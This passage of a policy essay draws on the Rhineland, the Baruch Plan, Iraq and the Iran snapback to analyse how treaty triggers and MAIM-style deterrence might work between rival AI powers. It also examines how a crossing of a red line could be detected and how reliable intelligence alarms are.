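On 7 March 1936 the first of some 30,000 German troops marched into the demilitarized Rhineland. Germany announced that it was no longer bound by the Locarno treaty, claiming that France's new treaty with the Soviet Union had already ended it. France and Belgium went to the Council of the League of Nations the next day. On 19 March the Council found unanimously that Germany had broken Article 43 of the Treaty of Versailles. Germany voted against, but under the rules its vote did not count.

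Germany's march into the Rhineland was public, the League Council ruled on it within twelve days, and Germany had no veto. Yet nobody used force. According to the State Department's account, the other Locarno powers avoided the urgent procedure by not calling the march an unprovoked act of aggression. No German soldier had crossed a frontier or started fighting, and the powers never decided whether troops spread among several garrison towns counted as an "assembly" of forces.

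That wording gave them an excuse for not acting at once, but it doesn't explain what they did after 19 March. The Council's finding set off the ordinary procedure, which had none of these extra conditions. But the treaty did not define "assistance", just as the Cyprus treaty later did not define "action". The four powers instead proposed talks and an international force along the border. Germany refused. The Council kept the matter on its agenda until 1939 and then stopped meeting.

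The governments failed to act mainly because they did not want a war over the Rhineland. Many people in Britain thought the Germans were only moving into their own territory. French generals overestimated the German force and wanted to mobilise before taking any serious action, but the caretaker government was unwilling to order mobilisation weeks before an election. Hitler's interpreter later recalled him saying that he would have had to withdraw if the French had marched, though historians disagree about whether he would have. A better-drafted treaty would have removed an excuse for inaction, but the governments would have been just as reluctant to fight.

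### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, presented a UN commission with the American plan for controlling atomic energy. Most of the plan came from a report by a State Department committee, which wanted an international authority to run all dangerous atomic work worldwide. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the report deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that America distrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch insisted on adding penalties.

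Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, listed five violations:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
- possessing or separating material that could be used in a bomb
- seizing a plant that the authority owned or licensed
- wilfully interfering with the authority's work
- running a dangerous project without a licence

The last item would have made detection much easier. Under it, only the authority could lawfully do dangerous work, so a plant doing such work under anyone else's control would have been an "unambiguous danger signal", and inspectors would not have had to work out what its owner meant to do with it. A and B could copy this by requiring registration of every data centre above a certain size. B's undeclared building would then be a breach even if it really were used for weather forecasting, and an honest forecaster could avoid trouble by registering. As with any early trigger,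 though, the breach would justify an inspection much more easily than an attack.

Baruch was much vaguer about the response. He left the severity of the penalties to the nations, and insisted only that they come quickly and that no state could veto them. He estimated that a state that seized a plant might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate in the Security Council.

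The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later. He wanted a treaty banning atomic weapons first and enforcement measures considered afterwards, and he refused to give up the veto. The Department of Energy notes that most UN members were closer to the United States than to the Soviet Union. Without a veto, Moscow would have had to let mostly unfriendly states decide when it had broken the rules. Baruch's plan would also have taken effect in stages, with the United States giving up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called this a way to preserve the American monopoly.

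These objections were reasonable, but meeting them would probably not have saved the plan. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Soviet documents discussed in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that he was willing to propose permanent international inspection, but within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides at the time that his government wanted to pursue its policies without outside control. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. At the end of 1946 the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, and the plan was dead within months.

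It is also unclear what abolishing the veto would have achieved. Time's *The Inflexibles*, written during the talks, objected that a nation immoral enough to commit a major violation would probably refuse its punishment too, whatever it had signed. Removing the veto would have made it lawful to punish the Soviet Union, but somebody would still have had to do it, which could have meant a world war. The commission's report suggested that a violation might be grave enough to give other states a right of self-defence. But Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and states have not generally accepted that breaking an arms control treaty counts as one.

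A and B would face the same problem over the order of steps. If A is ahead in AI and wants B to stop before A gives up its lead, B will see the proposal much as Molotov saw Baruch's. Two states that are nearly level in AI could stop on the same day, though they would also be the most tempted to cheat.

### Iraq

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, Security Council Resolution 678 authorised states helping Kuwait to use "all necessary means" to drive Iraq out and restore peace in the area. Resolution 687, of April 1991, set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and any missile with a range of more than 150 kilometres, and let inspectors verify that it had done so. The resolution left further steps to the Council and did not expressly authorise states to attack again if Iraq failed to comply.

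The United States and Britain argued that Resolution 687 had only suspended the authority to use force, and that a serious enough breach would revive it. They relied on this argument when they bombed Iraq in 1998, after inspectors reported that Iraq was obstructing them.

Resolution 1441, which the UN Security Council adopted unanimously in November 2002, declared Iraq in "material breach" and gave it a final opportunity to comply. False declarations together with a failure to cooperate would be a further material breach, which would be reported to the Council "for assessment". The Council would then meet to consider the situation. The resolution also recalled earlier warnings of "serious consequences".

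The text did not settle whether the Council had to decide anything at that meeting. The American ambassador, John Negroponte, assured the other members that the resolution contained no "hidden triggers" and no "automaticity", but added that it did not stop any state from enforcing the Council's demands. France, Russia and China declared that it ruled out any automatic use of force. The governments had voted for the same text but interpreted it differently, much as Greece and Turkey had when they signed the treaty on Cyprus.

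Supporters of the revival argument could say that a duty to "consider" is not a duty to authorise, and that France and Russia had failed to get clearer words into the text. Opponents replied that Resolution 678 was about freeing Kuwait, and that only the Council could revive authority it had suspended. The opponents have the better argument, because sending a breach to the Council for assessment would have had little purpose if any member could go to war whatever the Council concluded. Most international lawyers agree with them. Even Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, advised on 7 March 2003 that a second resolution would be the safest legal course, though he thought a reasonable case could be made without one. Ten days later, in a published answer to Parliament, he said that force was lawful and left out his doubts. By then, Britain and the United States had given up seeking a second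 resolution because they could not get one through the Council.

The inspectors were still working less than two weeks before the invasion began on 20 March. On 7 March, Hans Blix, who led the UN team, told the Council that Iraq was destroying missiles that exceeded the permitted range and that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme and said that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic.

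The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, published its main findings in 2004. It found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons the same year. The team did find a few old chemical shells and work on missiles that exceeded the range limit. It concluded that Saddam Hussein hoped to rebuild some of his weapons once sanctions ended, and that he had let other countries keep doubting that he had disarmed, partly to deter Iran.

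Iraq had broken the terms of the ceasefire, but it did not have the suspected weapons that made the breach seem to justify a war. It had destroyed much of its arsenal in secret and without proper records, so by 2002 it could not prove that it had done so. B could have the same problem if the agreement required it to account for all its chips. A company that had lost its records of last year's computing would be in breach, and A might assume that the missing records described a prohibited run.

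Who did the judging mattered as much as the quality of the evidence. The inspectors were closest to the facts and asked for more time, but they had no power to prevent an attack. The two governments surest of their evidence also decided that they could act on it.

### Snapback

Under the 2015 nuclear deal (the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action), Iran accepted intrusive inspections and limits on its nuclear programme, and the Security Council lifted its sanctions. Western governments wanted a way to bring the sanctions back that Russia and China could not block. Under the "snapback" procedure in Resolution 2231, the Council would vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, so any permanent member could restore them with a veto.

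Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by another. The old sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. A veto could therefore help restore the sanctions but not block them, which Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, calls a reverse veto. The Council adopted Resolution 2231, which contained these terms, unanimously (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015). Russia and China thus agreed in advance to something close to what Stalin had refused, although they gave up only the power to protect Iran, not themselves.

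The United States left the deal in 2018, and about a year later Iran began to reduce its compliance. In 2020 the Trump administration tried to use snapback anyway, arguing that the resolution still named America as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected, including Britain and France, and the attempt failed.

Britain, France and Germany started the process again on 28 August 2025. A vote to keep the sanctions lifted failed on 19 September. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia supported it. Russia and China then proposed a delay, which also failed. By the Europeans' account, the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September. The three governments had acted seven weeks before the resolution and its snapback provision were due to expire. A state that is about to lose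 a right has a reason to use it even if talks are continuing, and A and B would create the same pressure if they put an end date on their own trigger.

Russia, China and Iran answered that snapback had never happened and that the sanctions ended for good on 18 October 2025. According to Sedehi, they argued that the Europeans had not negotiated in good faith, since Iran had signed a new inspection agreement with the IAEA on 9 September, and had skipped the talks the deal required before anyone could go to the Council. The Europeans had started that process in 2020 but never completed it, and they had once made the same complaint about Iran. The three governments also argued that states that had failed to deliver the promised trade and finance could not rely on the deal.

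The Europeans can reply that the snapback paragraph mentions only a notification and 30 days. The complaint about skipped talks holds only if the deal's own procedure is part of that paragraph, which is arguable because the deal is annexed to the resolution. The last argument is weaker because the International Court of Justice has been reluctant to deny states their rights because of their own misconduct. But no court has ruled on these arguments, and the resolution didn't appoint anyone to decide whether a notification was valid.

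Although Russia and China could not prevent the sanctions from returning, they could block UN monitoring of them. The committee that oversees the sanctions works by consensus, so either state can block even its agenda. By September 2026 the committee had not met in the year since its revival, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. Later that month the two states vetoed an extension for its panel of experts, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). Britain maintains that the sanctions still bind every UN member. Sedehi expects many states to use the dispute as a reason not to apply them.

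It is hard to say how snapback affected Iran's behaviour, because the American and Israeli strikes came first. The IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors in June 2025, two months before the Europeans triggered snapback, so snapback did not cause the original loss of access. It did not restore access either, and Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) reported that the agency still could not verify Iran's highly enriched uranium in October 2026.

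### Different failures, different remedies

An agreement designed to prevent another Rhineland would make the response to a breach automatic, so that frightened or divided governments could not talk themselves out of it. To avoid another Iraq, it would allow for more checks and more time, but each remedy makes the other problem worse. An automatic military response would have been most dangerous in a case like Iraq, where the breach was partly real but the feared weapons were gone. Requiring further proof and another vote would have given the governments of 1936 another excuse not to act.

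Snapback offers a way to divide the two. The sanctions returned automatically, but the Council could lift them again if it had made a mistake. The agreement between A and B already works similarly, since A may stop chip sales as soon as the panel finds a breach but needs more than that finding before it may launch a cyber operation. It also has the weakness that the Europeans met, because if B can buy its chips from C, the measure depends on C's government, which may reject the panel's finding.

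Better evidence would have helped in only some of these cases. It might have prevented the war in Iraq, although the inspectors' doubts were already public. In 1936 nobody disputed where the German troops were, and in 2025 the argument was mostly about procedure and the Europeans' right to complain. A panel of engineers could settle how much computation B had used, but if B replied, as Germany did, that A had broken the agreement first, A and B would also need someone to rule on that claim.

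These cases also differ from the example in the balance of power. Germany accepted the limits on the Rhineland after losing a war, as Iraq did its ceasefire terms, and Iran was much weaker than the states it negotiated with. Only the Baruch Plan would have subjected two great powers to punishment for their own violations, and it was never adopted. It may be the most relevant of the four for two leading AI powers, though it shows only that one such plan failed, in a year when the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union was hurrying to build it.

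### What four cases cannot show

These cases are famous because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often triggers fail. When a trigger deters a violation, there is no crisis and little for historians to write about. A fair count must include limits that states respected because they feared the response, but these are hard to identify because a state that stays within a limit may never have wanted to cross it.

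Even these four agreements had periods when states largely complied, but there is no way to test whether they would have done so without the trigger. Germany kept its army out of the Rhineland for more than a decade after Locarno. It may have feared the guarantors, but Allied troops also occupied part of the region until 1930, and for some years after that Germany was too weak to risk a war. Iran kept largely to the 2015 limits until after the United States had left the deal. The threat of snapback may have contributed, but so may the money Iran expected from trade.

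Iraq is the hardest case to classify as a success or a failure. Inspections and sanctions pressured it into giving up its main weapons programmes, so Resolution 687 had achieved most of its purpose years before the 2003 invasion, but the governments that went to war considered the resolution a failure.

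## Red lines without a treaty, and how a crossing would be detected

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the regime that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose, A and B would not need a treaty. Each would draw its own red lines and threaten to sabotage the other's project if the other state crossed them. Nobody would rule on the evidence or limit the response, so a lot would depend on whether each state believed the other's threats and could tell when the other had crossed a line.

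### The argument for MAIM

The argument has four steps:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate its rivals or lose control of the system, and either would threaten the rivals' survival.
2. The rivals can disable the project before it succeeds.
3. They will do so, because they would rather risk a conflict than live with that threat.
4. So no state will make an open bid for dominance, since it would expect the bid to fail.

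The conclusion also assumes that the leading state foresees this and would rather back down than fight. Oscar Delaney makes that assumption explicit in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), which treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China would then attack effectively, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that all three would happen.

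Delaney's 25% is closer to the chance of a fight that ends in American restraint than to the chance that deterrence works. He counts the middle step as true only if attacks delay American AI by at least six months. If the threat alone persuaded the United States not to race, China would never need to attack, and that step would be false even though MAIM had worked.

Hendrycks and his co-authors say that MAIM already exists among AI powers, because large AI projects are easy to sabotage, and they recommend that states preserve it and make it safer. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the original paper blurs the claim and the recommendation. The difference matters because someone could expect sabotage but think it a terrible basis for peace, or doubt that MAIM exists today but want governments to build it.

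The recommendations in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, are mostly about what states should tell each other beforehand. They include explaining how sabotage would escalate, linking it to specific national security interests, and holding talks to clarify and revise red lines. States should also open their projects to verification and avoid protecting them in ways that look like preparation for a race. The simplest version of the proposal needs no treaty. The more stable versions include verification and enforcement, which would bring them close to the agreement between A and B.

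### Would a rival really be in danger?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that superintelligence would bring domination. When they wrote, China was only about six months behind the United States, and they thought it could probably steal a leading American model if it tried. Progress might stay gradual enough that nobody gained a large lead. Even a state that fell well behind could protect its nuclear weapons and keep its ability to retaliate.

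The last point is the most disputed. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has claimed that a superintelligence could find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. An article in Lawfare treats this as possible but suggests that nuclear arsenals might be quite resistant. Delaney thinks such an attack would probably leave dozens of warheads able to launch, which is more than enough to deter most governments.

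Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a lead of a few months could become enormous once AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They call this fully automated research an intelligence recursion, and distinguish it from research in which AI only helps people. They add that a state can't stake its security on the hope that the leading companies are wrong about what automated research will achieve.

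This is a good answer as far as it goes, because A does not have to be able to defeat B's nuclear forces, as long as B's leaders think it might. But they have to reach that view in time. Delaney observes that if progress is very fast, China may not notice until too late, and if it is slow, China may keep up and have little to fear. MAIM works best when progress falls between the two, over months or a few years. He also reports that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, and a government that does not believe in the danger will not threaten anybody over it.

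### What sabotage can achieve

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) uses deterrence theory to critique MAIM. The theory distinguishes denial, which deters an action by making it likely to fail, from punishment, which threatens consequences that outweigh the gains even if the action succeeds. MAIM is meant to work by denial, so it needs sabotage that reliably stops a project.

MIRI doubts that such sabotage exists. Developers watch training closely and can return to an earlier saved copy of the model if someone interferes with a run. According to MIRI, even Stuxnet affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games about superintelligence, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but the critique reports no game in which they halted one. As the critique acknowledges, the sample is small, and players know only what the game's designers assumed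 about sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced AI depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to hide easily underground. Most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could cut off their supply of chips for months or years. A developer could protect itself against all this, but doing so would slow it down. Delaney adds that a rival could make a model's owner afraid to trust it with military work by planting faults in it, or merely by claiming to have done so.

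MIRI concludes that a delay is too small a setback to deter a state that hopes for world domination. Whether that holds depends on how long the delay is compared with the state's lead. If state A is six months ahead of state B and an attack sets A back a year, A loses the lead it would need to dominate B. But A can retaliate, and if it sets B back a year too, it keeps its six-month lead. This is roughly what happened in the war games. Sabotage can therefore cancel a lead only if the leader can't or won't respond in kind.

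If denial is too weak, B may have to threaten punishment, such as attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI. MIRI considers that much more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM is useful even against a rival that refuses to stop, because it can push the rival towards less risky methods and force it to spend money on protection. A rival that keeps going also shows the others what it wants. This claim is much more modest than the one in the four steps, since the rival has not been deterred from making its bid.

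*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends nearly the opposite of MAIM, which is that the United States deter conflict by making its AI industry resilient. MAIM needs projects to stay vulnerable, so a government cannot fully follow both. Resilience would make B less tempted to attack, but it would also remove the check on A's project that was supposed to reassure B.

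### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

B may be able to damage A's project but not dare to. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a 2018 American nuclear policy document left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. They might also expect a missile strike on a data centre to provoke a stronger reaction than a cyberattack.

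Hendrycks and Khoja use the same American threat to argue a different point, that a vague threat can deter. American generals have never said exactly how bad a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a response, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, this example also supports Wildeford and Delaney, because the threat that protects the power grid may also protect American data centres.

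Their reply on attribution has a similar difficulty. Nuclear deterrence requires a state to know who attacked it so that it can retaliate against the right target. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't need this, since a project's failure is the same no matter who caused it. But they also want states to use early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. If state A cannot tell whether state B, some other state or a faulty power supply stopped its training run, it will not learn whose line it crossed or how to avoid crossing it again.

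Another objection is that states treat training AI models as normal business and bombing other countries' data centres as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as governments grasp the danger, and remark that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They say a bid for dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, and sabotage as self-defence. That argument may persuade a frightened government, but Walzer's conditions and the law on armed attack would still be obstacles.

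Critics at RAND, an American research organisation, worry that a state with poor intelligence would attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja say that this danger comes from the race itself, and that MAIM would reduce it by replacing improvised attacks with limits that states have discussed. They are partly right, because governments may sabotage each other's AI with or without MAIM. But they compare the best version of MAIM, which includes talks and verification, to a race that has neither. A government could also adopt MAIM's threats without the talks, and might then find attacking more acceptable than before even though its intelligence had not improved.

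Even a successful threat may produce the wrong response. Delaney thinks American leaders might refuse to back down because giving in to China would look weak. Wildeford and Delaney describe another course, in which the United States promises massive retaliation, protects its data centres and hides how far its projects have got. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear coordination. The secrecy would also deprive China of the information it needs to avoid attacking by mistake.

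### How precise a red line must be

MIRI lists seven conditions for deterrence, three of which concern the line itself. A rival must be unable to do what the threatening state fears without crossing the line, others must be able to monitor whether it has been crossed, and the state that draws it must be able to explain it clearly. The other four are that the threatening state has the means to act, that it has the will to act, that the threatened penalty outweighs the rival's gain, and that the rival responds to incentives.

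Hendrycks and Khoja's main example of a red line is an intelligence recursion. MIRI objects that this is about the last point at which anyone could react. The step from permitted automation to a decisive advantage might be short, and a rival could approach the line so gradually that no single advance seemed worth a crisis, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. Drawing the line earlier, at abilities that might lead to automated research, is also difficult, because a model that gets better at ordinary programming probably gets better at AI research too. Developers also can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can often make it more capable after training ends.

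Hendrycks and Khoja respond that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs exact lines announced in advance, since courts apply words like "reasonable" every day. They accept that a term as empty as "artificial general intelligence" would not work as a line. But states could begin with a rough limit and refine it through talks, and if the talks failed, a first act of sabotage would show where the line was. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Nobody knows exactly what a pilot must do to get shot down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would never shoot.

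A vague red line can deter, but the examples used to show this are easier cases than AI. If a state blacks out another country or flies a fighter over its border, everyone can see that something has happened, and the uncertainty is mostly about how the victim will respond. But people could argue for months about whether an AI laboratory had begun a recursion. The comparison with legal standards of reasonableness is also weak, because a court eventually decides what was reasonable, while under MAIM the state that feels threatened decides for itself.

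This line may be near. In a 2026 report on automated AI research, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, discusses a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies said the companies were close to full automation. The signatories wanted the American government to build the capacity to slow that research through international coordination. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI ability and to prepare ways of verifying them.

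MIRI would move the line much earlier, to the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Outsiders could monitor these more easily, but states would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI. Even if A keeps its public line vague, its own analysts can't watch for a crossing unless they know what evidence would indicate one.

### Stokes's report and a Chinese reply

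In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States work out the details before a crisis. Stokes, a former White House official, defines AGI as AI that can match human performance on a wide variety of tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. He wants the government to track the resources going into AGI and when leading systems reach important levels of performance. He also wants it to run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

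TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes the report's discussion of the options, in which Stokes writes that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" and calls missile and bomb attacks the last and most dangerous option. The report's own summary recommends an exercise, although the headline makes the report sound like a call to start bombing. The exercise might well convince the officials taking part that they should never attempt a strike.

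Stokes is also less sure than Hendrycks and Khoja that the first state to build AGI would dominate. That state would still have to turn AGI into wealth, weapons or influence, and he thinks this might sometimes be unworkable. He warns that AGI's arrival may be neither sudden nor observable. If so, the United States might not know when to use the plans it had rehearsed.

His approach is much more one-sided than MAIM. He recommends talks with China, but also wants the United States to keep its technology from helping Chinese AI and to prepare to steal AGI if China builds it first. Under MAIM, each side is also supposed to restrain its own project. Delaney argues that if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead, the United States would probably escalate. China would have the same reason to reject an American red line if the United States kept racing.

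*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a response in China's state-run Global Times, calls talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warns of war between nuclear powers. It argues that the global digital order would collapse if any country could label another's supercomputers or power grid a strategic threat, and calls for open cooperation on AI instead.

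This is a newspaper commentary, so it does not establish what the Chinese government would do. It also doesn't address how China would respond if the United States were about to build superintelligence first, which is the most important question for MAIM. Much of the American debate assumes that China would be the attacker, but Global Times treats attacks on data centres only as an American fantasy. The article shows how easily people in the other country can take a proposal to study intervention as a threat. Stokes's own account also gives reason to be cautious in judging Chinese intentions. He finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and perhaps never will.

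### What outsiders could see

A state could draw a red line at a collection of chips, a large training run, automated research, a dangerous test result or an attempt to hide any of these. The evidence available for each is very different.

| Event | Evidence from outside | What usually requires access or an insider | A common innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many AI chips in one place | Construction, power lines, cooling, chip sales | How many chips are installed and working | The chips serve paying customers |
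| A training run above a limit | Sometimes a pattern of power use | What the chips are calculating | Many smaller jobs are running together |
| Automated AI research | Publications, unusually fast progress | How much people still decide | Engineers are using ordinary coding tools |
| A dangerous test result | Almost nothing | The result and how testers got it | Developers ran the test to make the model safer |
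| Concealment | Camouflage, false shipping papers, refused visits | What the state is hiding | It is guarding trade secrets or fears an attack |

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they need from the state under suspicion. Satellites, energy data, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers need little or none. Inspectors need permission to enter data centres, chip factories and developers' offices. Location tracking and automatic reporting depend on features built into the chips. Without a treaty, MAIM would have to rely mainly on satellites, records and informants.

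Chips are the easiest of these to watch, at least in very large numbers. An H100 with its share of servers and cooling uses about 1.4 kilowatts, so ten thousand would draw roughly 14 megawatts. Satellites can photograph the cooling equipment and power lines for a site that size, and analysts can compare the site with records of chip sales. But the limit between A and B is low enough that a slow project could reach it without a site that large. A hundred H100s could do so in about eight months on 140 kilowatts, roughly the average demand of a hundred American homes. Satellites are therefore better suited to enforcing a high limit than a low one. To enforce a low limit, A would need an almost complete record of where the world's chips are, and smuggled or secretly made chips wouldn't be in it.

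Older arms control was easier in this respect, because a weapon's appearance often showed what it was for. In 1983 American satellites found the Soviet Union building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inland in Siberia. A 1972 treaty on missile defence allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outwards. Moscow claimed that the radar was for tracking spacecraft and did not admit the violation until 1989, but the radar's position and direction were already strong evidence against that claim. A data centre has no comparable feature that shows its purpose, since the same chips can train a model or serve customers.

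Power data may help a little to identify a training run. Training tends to keep thousands of chips busy day and night, whereas the load from serving customers rises and falls. An operator can hide the difference by giving idle chips other work. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a more reliable method. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training, and inspectors would check the records from a sample of chips against the developer's account. The inspectors would have to know that the chips existed, and B would have to let them in, so the method is suited to a treaty.

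Automated research is the event Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter, and it is among the hardest to detect. It uses the same kinds of chips as other AI work, and satellite images can't show when people stop making the important decisions. An employee, or a spy with the company's internal records, might know how much of the research was automated, but even two honest employees could disagree about whether people were directing it or merely approving it.

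Outsiders would learn of a dangerous test result only if someone told them or they stole the data. Suppose tests show that a model in state B can plan a devastating cyberattack. If state A has said it will respond to such a result with sabotage, B's developers have a good reason to stop testing for it. A red line at refusing to test or to share the results would avoid penalising developers who look for danger and report it.

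Concealment can be easier to detect than the activity it hides. The 1972 missile defence treaty prohibited deliberate concealment that impeded verification by national technical means, such as satellites. A state could adopt a similar red line for AI, but it would first have to say what kinds of secrecy it accepted, because companies hide their research from competitors and sensible developers try to stop thieves from copying their models. Delaney notes that someone who favours MAIM might advise against the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see into each other's projects. But weaker security also helps smaller states and criminals steal models.

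MIRI argues that this part of MAIM is circular. Its defenders say that threats of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspection, but such a threat is of little use unless the state making it can already detect when a red line has been crossed. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can start with ordinary spying and add verification later. That may work for detecting an enormous data centre, but it is much less promising for detecting a gradual change in who does the research inside one.

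### What an alarm is worth

All these methods produce false alarms, which matter more than one might expect because hidden projects are probably rare. Suppose A is watching suspicious buildings in B, and 5% of them contain a prohibited project. A's detection system flags 80% of the buildings that contain one and 10% of those that don't. These figures are invented but not especially pessimistic.

Out of 1,000 such buildings, 50 contain a project, and the system raises an alarm for 40 of them. It also raises an alarm for 95 of the 950 innocent buildings. That makes 135 alarms, of which only 40 are true:

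P(project | alarm) = (0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 30%

Even with a system that detects four projects out of five, about seven alarms in ten are false, so if A bombed every building that set off an alarm, most of the buildings it hit would contain no such project.

Suppose a second system of the same quality examines the 135 buildings, and its mistakes are independent of the first system's. It raises an alarm for 32 of the 40 real projects and, on average, for 9.5 of the 95 innocent buildings. A building with two alarms therefore has about a 77% chance of containing a project. That is much higher than with one alarm, but if A acted on two alarms, it would still be wrong almost one time in four.

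The result also depends heavily on how common hidden projects were to begin with, and nobody knows that figure.

| Chance of a project before any alarm | After one alarm | After two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 39% |
| 5% | 30% | 77% |
| 20% | 67% | 94% |

Two analysts who agree completely about the photographs could therefore disagree about what to do. One might start at 1% because B has kept its promises for years, and the other at 20% because B has just quarrelled with A.

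An alarm that is probably false can still justify a mild response. In 1998 American intelligence agencies suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear facility in tunnels at Kumchang-ri. After months of negotiation, an American team visited the site in May 1999 and found it unfinished and largely empty. A 30% chance of a hidden project would be a good reason to request a visit like this, but not to bomb the site.

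### When two sources are really one

The jump from 30% to 77% assumes that the second system's errors are independent of the first's, which is rarely true of real sources. In the example, A has photographs of the building and a former engineer's word that a prohibited run is under way. If the engineer told A where to point its satellites, the analysts knew his claim when they studied the photographs, and it may have influenced their reading. If he inferred the training run from the large cooling system, the photographs show only the clue he had already relied on.

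Suppose the two sources share enough information that, when the first wrongly flags an innocent building, the second does too half the time. Both then flag 32 real projects and 47.5 innocent buildings, so the chance that a building flagged by both is a real project is only about 40%. If the second report merely repeats the first, the chance stays at 30%. Allied intelligence agencies can repeat each other without noticing when they rely on the same informant, as partly happened with claims about mobile weapons laboratories in Iraq.

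A can also mislead itself by counting only the alarms and ignoring the sources that found nothing. Suppose it has ten independent sources of the same quality and acts whenever at least two of them report a project. At least two would give a false alarm for a building with no project about 26% of the time. A building that met this rule would have about a 17% chance of containing a project, which is lower than after one alarm from a single source. If A had only two sources and the second stayed silent after the first raised an alarm, the chance of a project would fall from 30% to about 9%.

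Deliberate deception makes this worse. B could build decoys to waste A's attention, or study what sets off A's alarms and avoid it. A third state that wanted A to attack B could feed the same false story to several of A's sources, and each would seem to confirm the others.

A rule that requires two independent sources therefore has to cover where each source got its information. The five engineers on the panel would need to know who first mentioned the building, what the photo analysts had read beforehand and which sources had found nothing. A's intelligence services may refuse to tell them, because the answers could expose an informant in B.

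## Draft rules for permitted preventive action

A and B's five engineers would judge A's evidence before A acted and its conduct afterwards. In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed the same two checks for any state that meant to use force before a danger was imminent. They were writing in the months after the invasion of Iraq. The MIRI draft treaty of 2025 deals with AI directly, and it leaves far more to the judgment of the state that acts.

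### Answering for a preventive war

Under the 2004 proposal, a state that wanted to attack would go through these steps:

1. It signs a contract with a diverse group of other states, as a condition of getting permission.
2. It presents its evidence to the Security Council and agrees in advance to accept an outside review.
3. If it attacks, an impartial commission examines whether the attack was proportionate and whether states on both sides of the debate had described the facts accurately.
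4. Depending on the findings, the attacker or the states that opposed the attack pay a penalty.
5. If the Council blocks the attack, the state may take its case to a coalition of democratic states, which has its own checks before and after.

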